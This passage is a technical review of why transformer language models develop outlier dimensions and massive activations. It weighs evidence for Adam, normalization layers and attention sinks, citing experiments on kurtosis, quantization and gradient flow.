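Both rotated models reached the same loss as the baseline, after slight early differences that shrank to the level of noise within about a billion tokens. Transformers therefore don't need outlier dimensions to perform well, at least at this size. Dettmers and colleagues damaged models by setting the outlier coordinates to zero. That is compatible with this result, because a model depends on the directions it learned to use, and a model trained differently can use others. The rotated models may contain very large components that aren't aligned with any axis, since kurtosis can't detect those.

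*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, by Zhang, Maes and colleagues, shows that Adam trains transformers worse under random rotations of the whole parameter space. This is consistent with the unchanged loss in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, whose rotations affect only the side of each matrix that faces the residual stream. Individual neurons and attention heads keep their own axes, so Adam can still adapt to each of them separately.

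### A verdict by elimination

After setting aside LayerNorm and rounding, Elhage and colleagues were left with Adam as "the strongest basis-dependent operation we're aware of". They called this conclusion provisional because they considered the evidence against rounding strong but not conclusive, and because an unidentified mechanism might also be at work. They mentioned further experiments that could settle the matter but decided not to pursue them.

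Their caution was justified, because they trained every model with Adam. The two training experiments do narrow down the cause of the alignment considerably. That cause acts in the axes of the stored weights and needs many layers that share those axes. Adam fits this description, but so would rounding the weights themselves, or drawing the starting weights from a distribution that isn't quite Gaussian, which would favour the axes slightly from the first step. The experimenters considered only a few possible causes, which weakens the case for Adam by elimination.

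### Replacing Adam with SGD

The next step was to train the same model with an optimizer that has no preferred axes. In a 2024 LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus reported running this experiment with SGD and credited Elhage and colleagues with suggesting it.

SGD trains transformers very slowly, so Caples and Neuhaus needed a model small enough to train for a long time but large enough to develop outliers. They trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple English children's stories on which models with about 10 million parameters learn to write coherent text. With Adam, training took less than 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The model developed clear outlier dimensions, and its excess kurtosis rose above 100. Caples and Neuhaus plotted the middle-layer activations at the last token of "Lilly saw a big red apple!" during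 training, and a few coordinates moved steadily away from the rest.

They then trained the same model with SGD and momentum until it reached the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps. The model's excess kurtosis stayed at about 0 throughout.

Matching the loss was important because SGD learns so slowly that, after an equal number of steps, a lack of outliers might only have meant that the model had not learned much yet. The comparison also rules out most of the alternative explanations that Elhage and colleagues had left open. Any unknown mechanism in the architecture or the text, and any rounding of the weights, would have been present in both runs, and none of them produced outliers without Adam.

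Caples and Neuhaus write that they "conclusively" show Adam to be the primary cause. That is fair for the alignment with coordinate axes in this model, but the claim needs qualifying in three other respects.

The symmetry argument predicts an excess kurtosis of 0 for SGD whatever else happens inside the model, even if the model has a huge component at an angle to every axis. The experiment therefore shows that large activations end up on the axes when Adam does the training, but not that Adam makes them large. That may be all that matters for storing activations in 8 bits, but it only partly explains why the model needs a large component in the first place.

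The evidence also comes from one small model and very simple text. No one objected to this in the comments under the post, and one reader wrote that they had expected the result. The small scale matters little for SGD, since the symmetry argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the data. It matters more for Adam, because the argument doesn't guarantee that Adam produces outliers in every model. A commenter on Conjecture's survey pointed out that the developers of GLM-130B, a language model with 130 billion parameters, had reported no outlier features. If they trained it with a variant of Adam, as nearly everyone does at that scale, then Adam is not sufficient to produce outliers.

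Besides treating the axes differently from SGD, Adam adapts its step sizes, reaches a low loss far sooner and takes a different path there, so comparing the two optimizers doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. To isolate it, Kaul and colleagues built OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's other properties but computes its running averages in a rotated set of axes. The outliers almost disappeared. They attribute the outliers to running averages of the gradient, its square, or both. The average of the squares is the more likely cause, because momentum, which is a running average of the gradient, preserves the rotation symmetry, and Caples and Neuhaus saw no outliers when they used it with SGD.

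To avoid the problem of SGD's slowness on language, He and colleagues compared the optimizers on images. A version of their paper titled *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports on a six-layer network without attention, 1,024 coordinates wide, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. SGD learned as quickly as Adam there, and Adam still produced higher kurtosis in every comparison. With normalization before each layer, kurtosis under SGD fell during training. But with either optimizer, models with normalization had higher kurtosis than models without it, so the optimizer was not the only factor. The effect was also weaker than in language models, and kurtosis in individual layers peaked at around 40 under Adam.

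Under the post by Caples and Neuhaus, one reader also asked about AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that keeps a longer memory of past gradients. The reply was that AdEMAMix still works on each element separately, so the explanation should apply to it too. Another reader asked whether layer normalization would even out the activations, so that one could keep Adam's adaptive learning rates. It would not, because the models that have outliers already contain such layers. Layer normalization divides the whole vector by one number, which leaves the ratio between its largest and its typical coordinate unchanged. Evening out the coordinates would take a layer that normalizes each coordinate separately over many tokens.

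### Switching from Adam to SGD in mid-training

In the discussion, Caples guessed that a model trained with Adam would keep its privileged basis if training continued with SGD. SGD treats all directions alike, so it doesn't push features off the axes if they already lie along them. Models trained with SGD from the start lack a privileged basis only because random initialization is exceedingly unlikely to produce one.

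He had not run the experiment, but another forum post, *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers*, describes a relevant toy model. The model has two coordinates and no layers, and it learns to predict the next digit in a sequence. Its prediction for a digit depends on the product of input and output weights. When it was trained with SGD from an ordinary random start, the solution spread over both coordinates. When the first coordinate's input weights were set to 10 instead, the whole solution settled in that coordinate, and the output weights of the second stayed at zero. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the coordinate with large inputs learns first, and once it fits the data there is no error left to train the other.

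SGD kept an existing alignment, as Caples's argument predicts. A real model that switches optimizers after months of training also has weight decay and many more directions to move in. The toy model can't show whether the alignment would fade over a long enough run.

The same post follows a transformer of GPT-2 size, with 768 coordinates, through its first 600 training steps. The value of coordinate 275 came to reflect how uncertain the model was about the next token. The author traced this back to the word "the", which makes up 3.4 percent of the training text. The word's randomly drawn starting vector had its most extreme entry, −3.72, in coordinate 275. The output weights picked up this imbalance on the first step, and the feed-forward layers amplified it on the second by pushing the coordinate further down for 98 percent of inputs. Coordinates 573 and 360 developed the same pattern more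 weakly, and no others did.

This is a plausible explanation of how chance decides which coordinate becomes special, but a less convincing one of why so few do. Of 768 Gaussian draws, about 35 should lie more than two standard deviations from zero, and an optimizer with no preferred axes should amplify the whole direction, roughly preserving its proportions. Only three coordinates stood out, which suggests that something in the training favoured the axes. The author didn't compare optimizers at this scale, so the experiments don't establish what it was.

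### Privileged directions that are not coordinate axes

Perhaps very little of the residual stream is privileged in this sense. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared independently trained transformers, from a two-layer model up to Pythia-70m, a small open language model. McCann reports that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation, and that one fitted rotation matrix is enough to transfer feature dictionaries and steering vectors (directions added to the stream to change a model's behaviour) from one model to another.

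Adam works the same way under any reordering or sign change of the coordinates. If it aligned every feature with an axis, two models should therefore differ mainly by a reordering of coordinates and some sign changes, which is a very special kind of rotation. A random-looking rotation suggests that most features point in arbitrary directions. Outlier dimensions are compatible with this, because a matrix with several hundred rows could map a handful of outlier axes onto each other and still look random overall. McCann's result, if it holds up, would mean that the axes influence only a few coordinates.

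*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses the word "privileged" in a different sense. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector in the model's final matrix, and the model predicts the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the residual stream. Guda calls that vector the prediction direction. For a set of prompts, Guda removes the component along this direction from each residual-stream vector. Guda then sorts what remains into layers of decreasing variance using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

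In two forum posts about this work, Guda argues, based on 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, that directions tied to a model's function can be privileged as well as fixed coordinates. In these models, the high-variance group of directions stays narrow however wide the model is. Scrambling it usually changes the next token and often the whole character of the response, while scrambling later groups tends to change the text only after several tokens.

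The size of these effects means little because the controls are too weak. To show that the prediction direction is special, Guda would need to repeat the analysis with other tokens in place of the predicted one, such as a close competitor or an unrelated word, and lists this among the open questions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would typically lie about 87 degrees from the space spanned by any ten axes, so it is unsurprising that the prediction direction is almost perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance, though Guda finds this striking.

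The scrambling experiments have a related problem. Rotating the part of a vector that varies most across prompts moves the vector much further than rotating a part that varies little, so the earlier and larger changes in output may result from larger disturbances. Guda's comparison with 12 random directions doesn't rule this out, because random directions mostly carry little variance, and the second post concedes that it is not a clean control. The narrowness of the group also depends at least partly on the prompts. In further experiments by Guda, the group widened when the prompts contained more distinct items but hardly changed when the same questions were reworded.

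Some of these findings might hold up with better controls, but they would still concern a different question from the one Elhage and colleagues asked. If someone rotates the residual stream and all the weights that read from or write to it, the prediction direction rotates too, because it is a row of one of those weight matrices. A transformer trained with SGD has prediction directions, like one trained with Adam, and some of its directions matter far more than others. This is consistent with the symmetry argument, which rules out only a systematic preference for the axes in which the computer stores the weights.

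## The case that normalization layers create outliers

A normalization layer could produce outlier dimensions because its learned gains enlarge particular coordinates, or because dividing every vector by its own size encourages large values even without gains. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of separate gains by switching to RMSNorm with a single gain, but did not test the effect of the division.

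### Outlier gains in BERT

In BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed two coordinates with extreme gains and biases, 308 and 381. They found similar coordinates in five more models of the BERT family, although they had to loosen their criteria for two of the six models. In RoBERTa, zeroing the gain and bias of one outlier coordinate in every layer, 24 weights in total, raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Zeroing the second as well raised it to 7.85.

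The damage depends on more than the size of these weights. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest gains anywhere in BERT-base, along with their biases, the loss rose only to 2.74, compared with 4.53 when they zeroed the same number of weights at coordinates 308 and 381. They concluded that extreme weights matter most when they recur at the same coordinate throughout the model.

BERT's architecture suggests why. BERT is a post-norm model, which means that it normalizes the residual stream itself after adding each layer's output:

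$$h_\ell = \text{LayerNorm}(h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}))$$

The gains therefore multiply the stream directly, and their effects can compound across layers. Suppose the gain at coordinate 308 is 1.5 times the others in each of 12 layers, and ignore the mean subtraction and what the layers add. Dividing by the vector's size leaves the ratios between coordinates unchanged, so each layer makes coordinate 308 larger relative to the rest by a factor of 1.5. After 12 layers the total factor is $1.5^{12} \approx 130$. This compounding is the most plausible way for gains to create an outlier dimension.

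The zeroing experiments can't confirm that normalization layers create outliers. Setting a coordinate's gain and bias to zero removes that coordinate from the layer's output, which would lower the model's performance wherever the large values came from. The model can also learn to do without these coordinates. BERT-base lost 44 of its 89 points on a sentence-similarity task when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both coordinates after fine-tuning, but only 1.6 points when they zeroed them before fine-tuning.

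Kovaleva and colleagues also trained an eight-layer BERT from scratch. The gains and biases began to drift from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. By the end, one of the 512 coordinates had both an extreme gain and an extreme bias, while the published model of the same size had two. Two published copies of BERT-base also had outliers at different coordinates with opposite signs. This fits the symmetry argument, which implies that outliers arise at random coordinates.

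### The gain as an amplifier

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, examined the same LayerNorm gains in order to store BERT's activations in 6 bits. LayerNorm's gain and output both had outliers at coordinate 308. Because the biases were at most about 3 while the outputs reached −60, they disregarded the biases and called the gain a "sinful amplifier" of outliers.

Their remedy leaves the trained model's function unchanged. A matrix $W$ that multiplies a vector after the gains can absorb them:

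$$W(\gamma \odot x) = (W\,\text{diag}(\gamma))\,x$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\text{diag}(\gamma)$ is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The model can therefore quantize the vector before applying the gains, as long as the residual connection also applies them later. In a BERT model that classifies sentence sentiment, the cosine similarity between the 6-bit activations and the originals was 93 to 99 percent with the gains included and about 99 percent without them. On a question-answering benchmark, moving the gains raised a 6-bit RoBERTa's accuracy from 62 to 79 percent, compared with 93 percent at full precision.

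The activations without the gain still had outliers at the same coordinates, only weaker, so the gain was amplifying outliers already present in its input. In BERT, those outliers might themselves come from the gains of earlier layers, which the residual stream has already passed through, so we can't tell from a trained BERT which came first. Training a model without gains is a cleaner test.

### Outliers without gains

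He et al. used AdamW to train transformers with 130 million parameters on computer code, with LayerNorm, RMSNorm or RMSNorm without learned weights. Outliers appeared with all three. In the layer plotted in their main comparison, the model whose RMSNorm had no learned weights had the highest kurtosis.

They describe the peak as more than four orders of magnitude above the value at the start of training. Under their formula, kurtosis can only range from 1 to the model's width of 768, so an increase that large is possible only if the plots subtract 1 first. Subtracting 1 wouldn't change the ranking of the models.

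These were pre-norm models, in which each layer normalizes only the copy of the stream that it reads. The stream never passes through the gains, so their effect can't build up there as it might in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues also found influential coordinates in GPT-2, another pre-norm model, in the matrices that write to the stream. Zeroing one of these coordinates barely affected GPT-2, but zeroing six increased its perplexity more than 300-fold.

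Outliers therefore don't require the gains, at least in pre-norm models, which include most current language models. The gains may still enlarge outliers in post-norm models. Outliers also appeared in the post-norm transformers that He and colleagues studied, but that finding doesn't separate the effect of the gains from that of the division.

### Training without normalizing the stream

Testing the division itself is harder, because a transformer usually trains badly without normalization, which would make the comparison unfair. He and colleagues therefore designed the Outlier Protected block, which removes the normalization layers before attention and before the feed-forward layer and replaces the benefits they provide:

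$$\hat X = X + \beta_1\,\text{Attention}(X), \qquad X_{out} = \hat X + \beta_2\,\text{FeedForward}(\alpha \hat X)$$

The factors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are smaller than 1 and shrink what each layer adds to the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, normalization does this implicitly. The stream grows as layers add to it, but each layer receives a vector of standard size and adds an update of roughly constant size, so later updates are small relative to the stream. Without normalization, the updates would grow along with the stream. Theory suggests a factor of about $1/\sqrt{L}$ for $L$ layers, because the variances of $L$ independent updates then add up to a constant. He and colleagues initialized the factors at 0.1 in their 1.2-billion-parameter models and adjusted them during training.

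Attention needs a separate safeguard against large values in the stream. An attention head computes how much one token attends to another by multiplying a query vector from the first by a key vector from the second. If the stream's values double, both vectors double and the score quadruples. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, then gives nearly all the weight to a single token. This entropy collapse destabilizes training. The Outlier Protected block prevents it by normalizing the queries and keys, a technique called QK-Norm.

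The optional factor $\alpha$ keeps the inputs to the feed-forward layer's nonlinear function around 1 in size. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, doesn't need this factor because doubling its input doubles its output.

The Outlier Protected block needed QK-Norm to match the standard model. At 320 million parameters, the block and the standard model with LayerNorm both reached a perplexity of 16.2 on a collection of books. A model without normalization or QK-Norm reached 16.6, and its training failed unless it used a more numerically stable implementation of attention. At a lower, more stable learning rate, it reached only 17.4.

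The block still normalizes queries and keys, so calling it "unnormalized" is slightly loose, but it never divides the residual stream by its size.

### Results up to 7 billion parameters

At 1.2 billion parameters, the Outlier Protected model and the standard model both reached a perplexity of 13.9 after 4.2 billion tokens. Kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in one early layer of the standard model but never went much above 20 in the Outlier Protected model. He and colleagues then trained models of this size on about 90 billion tokens of web text. The losses remained close, and throughout training kurtosis was at least ten times lower without the normalization layers.

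He and colleagues' largest models had 7 billion parameters, about the size at which Dettmers and colleagues had expected systematic outliers to appear. With pre-normalization, kurtosis averaged over the layers exceeded 600. Without it, kurtosis peaked below 10 and the loss was the same, even though the settings had been tuned for the pre-norm model. This is the strongest result in favour of the normalization view, because the models with and without pre-normalization all used AdamW.

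But the 7-billion-parameter run was short. The model trained on 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, compared with 75 per parameter in the longer run of the 1.2-billion-parameter model. That was enough for outliers to form in the standard model, but not enough to show what would happen to the Outlier Protected block over a full training run, which He and colleagues didn't have the computing budget to do.

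The Outlier Protected block also made quantization easier. In models with 125 million parameters and the default training settings, converting weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4 in the standard model, but only from 15.6 to 16.0 in the Outlier Protected model.

### How much of the effect comes from removing the layers

The Outlier Protected block differs from a standard one in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't show which change matters. He and colleagues also made the changes one at a time in their 130-million-parameter model, repeating each run with three random seeds. The table shows one sequence of changes from the standard model to the full block. Token similarity is the root-mean-square cosine similarity between the activation vectors of different tokens. Both columns show the peak during training at the input to the second block.

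| Model, each row changing the one above | Token similarity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model with RMSNorm | 0.72 | 132 ± 21 |
| Layer outputs scaled down | 0.47 | 46 ± 14 |
| QK-Norm added | 0.24 | 13 ± 10 |
| No normalization before the feed-forward layer | 0.29 | 12 ± 8 |
| No normalization of the stream before queries and keys | 0.27 | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
| No normalization before attention values (the full block) | 0.17 | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

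He and colleagues made two changes before removing any normalization layers, and these reduced kurtosis by a factor of ten. One of the changes added a normalization step. Removing the layers then reduced kurtosis by another factor of three. The order of the changes may affect this split, and results vary widely between seeds, but removing normalization clearly accounts for only part of the difference between the two blocks.

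Another variant used QK-Norm and normalized the stream only before the queries and keys. Its kurtosis was 2.5, as low as the full block's, so normalizing the input to the attention scores appears harmless. Without QK-Norm, its kurtosis was 64, though this varied widely between seeds. Controlling the attention scores therefore matters a good deal for outliers.

He et al. suspect the normalization layers before the attention values and the feed-forward layer, because they make a layer's output independent of the residual stream's size. If the stream doubles in size, a layer with this normalization adds the same amount, while a layer without it adds twice as much. The two variants with the lowest kurtosis both lacked this normalization, but so did the variant with a kurtosis of 64, so removing it is not enough to prevent outliers.

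The cleanest evidence that normalization has an effect of its own comes from adding it back. He et al. restored a single LayerNorm to a 1.2-billion-parameter Outlier Protected model, just before the final prediction step. Kurtosis rose in the last few blocks before that LayerNorm and stayed about the same in earlier ones. The increase was small compared with the values in standard models, but it occurred where one would expect if the layers learned to produce outliers for the LayerNorm after them.

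### What a model could gain from an outlier

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that normalization encourages outliers because a large coordinate lets the model control the size of all the others. If a vector has 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100, its RMS is $\sqrt{(999 + 10{,}000)/1{,}000} \approx 3.3$, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.3. Earlier layers can therefore shrink or enlarge the rest of the normalized vector by making the outlier larger or smaller. The gain at the outlier's own coordinate is small, which suppresses the outlier after the others have been rescaled.

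Kovaleva and colleagues, by contrast, found extreme gains at the outlier coordinates in BERT, and Wei and colleagues describe them as amplifying the outliers. The two findings may be compatible, because the gain acts on the residual stream in BERT but affects only the next layer's input in a pre-norm model.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that removing normalization eliminates the outliers but harms performance or stability, while a separate learned rescaling of activations reduces the need for outliers without this harm. The results for the Outlier Protected block are consistent with this, since the block includes substitutes for normalization and had equal losses, while the unprotected version did worse.

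However, the rescaling mechanism doesn't explain why the outlier occupies a single coordinate. The RMS of a vector depends only on its length, so a large component in any direction would shrink the rest just as much. Per-coordinate gains can suppress only a component that lies on an axis, but the matrix applied next can remove a component in any direction. Models without gains also have outliers, so gains can't be the main reason that outliers align with coordinate axes.

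### Token similarity and kurtosis

He and colleagues looked for a link between normalization and outliers in how similar the activations of different tokens become. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot products between tokens, and $X^\top X$ contains those between coordinates. The squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum. The diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ are $n$ times the squared RMS size of each coordinate, so their squares add up to $n^2 d$ times the kurtosis. This gives

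$$n^2 d\cdot\text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right-hand side grows as tokens become more alike. It is $nd^2$ if all tokens are perpendicular and of equal length, and $n^2d^2$ if they are identical. He and colleagues argue that very similar tokens therefore tend to push kurtosis up.

They call this argument "not fully rigorous" because the second term on the left, which measures how strongly different coordinates vary together, can account for the increase instead. If every token has the vector $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, kurtosis is 1. If every token has the vector $(\sqrt d, 0, \ldots, 0)$, kurtosis is $d$. The tokens are identical to each other in both cases, and a rotation turns one case into the other without changing the right-hand side of the equation. Token similarity therefore does not determine whether a large shared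 component lies along an axis.

The equation does imply that high kurtosis requires high similarity when all tokens have vectors of equal length. Its second term can't be negative, so kurtosis can't exceed $d$ times the mean squared similarity over all pairs. A kurtosis of 1,000 at a width of 2,048 therefore requires a root-mean-square similarity of at least 0.7. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model with LayerNorm, the layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 had an average similarity above 0.8, and the two peaked at similar points in training. He et al. present this as support for their argument, but a huge coordinate shared by all tokens would itself make the tokens similar, so the match doesn't show which caused which.

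They also prove that, in the simple case where the coordinates are independent Gaussian variables and every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$, the kurtosis is about $1 + 2\rho^2$ for a large number of tokens. Even for identical tokens it reaches only 3, the value for a random direction. He and colleagues acknowledge the gap between this and the values of several hundred that they observed. Closing the gap requires something that favours the axes, and their assumptions include nothing that does.

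### Normalization and Adam together

He and colleagues attribute the extreme outliers in large language models to pre-normalization and diagonal optimizers acting together. This accounts for why removing normalization reduced kurtosis even in models trained with AdamW, and why optimizers that work in rotated axes reduced it even in models with gain-free normalization. "Pre-normalization" is probably too narrow, since their post-norm models and BERT also developed outliers.

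The similarity measurements suggest that normalization encourages a large component that many tokens share, and that Adam aligns this component with a few coordinates. The changes that lead to the Outlier Protected block reduced token similarity from 0.72 to 0.17, so the tokens no longer shared such a large component. With the rotated optimizers, token similarity was even higher than with Adam and kurtosis was still low, so the shared component apparently remained but lay at an angle to the axes. This interpretation would explain why changing either the architecture or the optimizer is enough to reduce kurtosis, but He and colleagues don't state it in this form, and the evidence comes from models with 130 million parameters.

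Even normalization layers and Adam together don't always produce extreme outliers. He and colleagues used AdamW to train a vision transformer, a pre-norm transformer that processes patches of an image instead of words. Its kurtosis, averaged over the layers, peaked at about 20, compared with about 4.5 for the Outlier Protected version, then fell sharply and ended below that version's. Language models of similar size reach much higher values, and He and colleagues conclude that neither the architecture nor the optimizer explains the difference. That leaves the data and the task, since the vision transformer was trained on photographs and their labels instead of running text.

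## The case that attention and token frequency create outliers

Some researchers explain outliers by their function in the model. Most of them tie that function to attention, and others tie it to how common each token is in the training text. An explanation based on attention can account for extreme values that appear only at the first token or at a full stop, while Adam and the normalization layers cannot, because they treat every token position alike.

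### Where a head puts its weight when it has nothing to add

An attention head gives every pair of tokens a score $z_{tj}$ for how relevant token $j$ is to token $t$. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors $v_j$, which hold the content it copies:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{z_{tj}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{tk}}}, \qquad y_t = \sum_j a_{tj}\,v_j$$

The weights are always positive and add up to 1. A head that matches closing brackets to opening ones has nothing useful to contribute in a text without brackets, but it must still assign a total weight of 1 to the tokens. Its output $y_t$ can be close to zero if nearly all the weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

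Concentrating attention weight on one token requires a large gap between its score and the others. Suppose a head sees 1,000 tokens, and 999 of them have a score of 0. The remaining token needs a score of 11.5 to leave only 1 percent of the weight on those 999, and 13.8 to leave 0.1 percent. Each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 to the required score. The weight on the other tokens never reaches zero.

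Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) based their explanation of outliers on this property in *Quantizable Transformers*. They recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward outputs of two late layers of BERT. Over 97 percent of these outliers were at separator tokens, full stops and commas, and they occupied only a few coordinates. One attention head they examined put nearly all its weight on the same kinds of token. Those tokens had small value vectors, so the head left the residual stream almost unchanged. A vision transformer showed a similar pattern, with background patches in place of punctuation.

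They propose that training first finds tokens with little content where heads can put their attention weight. The heads then need a wide range of scores, and because LayerNorm shrinks large values, the preceding feed-forward layer must write very large ones. Since softmax never outputs an exact zero, there is always a gradient pushing the scores further apart, so the outliers keep growing as long as training continues.

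The step about LayerNorm is the weakest. If 767 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 100, normalization turns the large one into 26.7. Raising it to 1,000 increases the normalized value only to 27.7, because that value can't exceed $\sqrt{768}$. Beyond a certain size, a larger outlier hardly changes the scores, so the need for a wide range can explain an outlier of 100 better than one of 1,000.

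### Letting heads do nothing

Bondarenko and colleagues tested their explanation by training models whose heads could output zero without outliers. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off what falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde a_{tj} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,a_{tj} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, every attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero and passes back no gradient. In BERT, this reduced the largest value in the attention outputs from 735 to 20. Perplexity after conversion to 8 bits fell from 1,294 to 4.55, close to the 4.49 of the ordinary model at full precision. Stretching the weights only at the upper end, so that some became exactly 1, left the largest value at 741. The lack of exact zeros in ordinary attention therefore seems to matter, as the explanation predicts.

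Clipping worked badly in OPT, which predicts the next word as GPT-2 does. In the 125-million-parameter version, the largest value fell from 340 to 63, but kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728 and the 8-bit model got worse. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. The kurtosis of a single token's vector can't exceed the model's width, which is 768 here, so these kurtosis values must pool many tokens and aren't comparable with Elhage and colleagues' figures.

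A second modification, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. It worked in every model tested. In the small OPT model, the largest value dropped to 8.7 and perplexity improved slightly, from 15.84 to 15.55. At 1.3 billion parameters, gating reduced 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still more than twice the full-precision value of about 12.

### Massive activations as constants

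BERT's outliers at punctuation resemble the massive activations that Sun and colleagues later described in much larger models. They changed four of these activations at a single early layer of LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to zero made perplexity overflow to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy unchanged. The model depends on these values, but they carry no information about the particular text, so Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases, constants that the network adds whatever the input.

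Normalization can make a token with massive activations act as a constant. If a token has values of 2,600 and 1,500 in two coordinates and about 0.2 in the other 4,094, its RMS is about 47. Ignoring the gains, RMSNorm turns the two large values into about 55 and 32 and the others into about 0.004. Almost no information about the original word remains, so the token's key and value vectors are practically the same in every text. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrated on such tokens starting one layer after the massive activations appeared. The heads copied nearly the same content from them to every token that attended to them.

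Sun and colleagues then gave the heads a constant of their own. They added a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ to each head, so that its output became

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\,v_j + a'_t\,v'$$

where $a'_t$ is the softmax weight that token $t$ gives to $k'$. A GPT-2 model trained in this way performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. Adding an extra token at the start of the text, on which heads could also park their weight, did not remove them. The result is good evidence that heads use massive activations to add constants, though only for a small GPT-2 model. Bondarenko and colleagues' heads added almost nothing and those in LLaMA2 added a fixed vector, but either way the head's contribution no longer depends on the text.

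### Gradients that pile up on one token

A constant doesn't have to be 10,000 times larger than its neighbours, because each layer in a pre-norm model receives a normalized copy of the stream, and the direction of a token's vector matters far more than its length. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, therefore looked for the cause of the extreme size in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients.

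The weights that carry values forward also carry gradients back. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at token $t$. Since $y_t$ contains $a_{ts}v_s$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{v_s}L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

If 2,000 later tokens each give half of their attention weight to the first token, it receives half of each of their gradients. Any component these gradients share adds up. Chen and colleagues call such a token a gradient sink. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in smaller models they trained, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens, and most of the excess came through the value vectors.

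A large activation reduces what reaches the earlier layers. For RMSNorm, leaving out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the derivative of the output $y$ with respect to the input $x$ is

$$J = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the vector of gains. The matrix in brackets removes the part of a vector that lies along $x$ and can't lengthen anything. The gradient with respect to the stream therefore satisfies

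$$\|\nabla_x L\| \;\le\; \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\text{RMS}(x)}\;\|\nabla_y L\|$$

If a normalization layer's gains are at most 1, the gradient at a token with an RMS of 47 shrinks by a factor of at least 47 as it passes back through the layer. Chen and colleagues found that attention amplified gradients most at the tokens with the largest activations and that normalization then shrank them most at those same tokens, so the gradient in the residual stream hardly changed from layer to layer.

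The inequality shows what a large norm achieves, but training minimizes the loss, and nothing in the loss directly rewards small gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore needed an experiment. They multiplied each value vector by

$$\phi = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}$$

with a learned constant $C$ for each head. Value vectors at attention sinks tend to be short, and one with a squared length of $C/9$ shrinks to a tenth. The gradient shrinks as well, which relieves the sink without any massive activation. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's typical gradient excess fell from 40 to 6. Attention sinks remained as strong as before, while the first token's vector became clearly shorter. The same happened at 1 billion parameters, with nearly identical perplexity on Wikipedia text (22.83 against 22.84).

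This change also alters what the heads copy forward, so Chen and colleagues did a control run with 300 million parameters that left the value vectors unchanged and scaled only the gradients. The attention sinks persisted and the massive activations shrank again. This is the best evidence that gradient pressure contributes to massive activations, because the forward computation was the same as in an ordinary model.

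McClendon and colleagues checked the inequality by zeroing large coordinates of the sink token one at a time in a model with 51 million parameters. The gradient times the token's RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, and zeroing the largest coordinate changed the RMS by only about 5 percent. The damping depends on the size of the whole token, and no single coordinate is essential to it. The coordinates that contribute most to that size also vary with the random seed.

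The backward account can also explain why Bondarenko and colleagues' gates work. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a gate reduces each later token's contribution to the gradient at the sink. The paper reports that in a model with 410 million parameters, gating lowered attention concentration, gradient amplification and massive activations together. We therefore can't tell from the success of gating whether massive activations come from the wide score range or from the gradients. Neither account easily explains why massive activations remained when Kaul and colleagues removed attention sinks with a modified softmax.

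### A second residual stream

If massive activations serve a purpose, they should reappear in architectures designed to prevent them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Maruthi Vemula tested this by splitting the residual stream in two. Layers could write to and erase from a scratch stream. At every step, a gate added a transformed copy of the scratch stream to a protected stream, and the model made its predictions from the protected stream alone. Vemula reasoned that if outliers arise because one stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final output, the protected stream should stay free of them.

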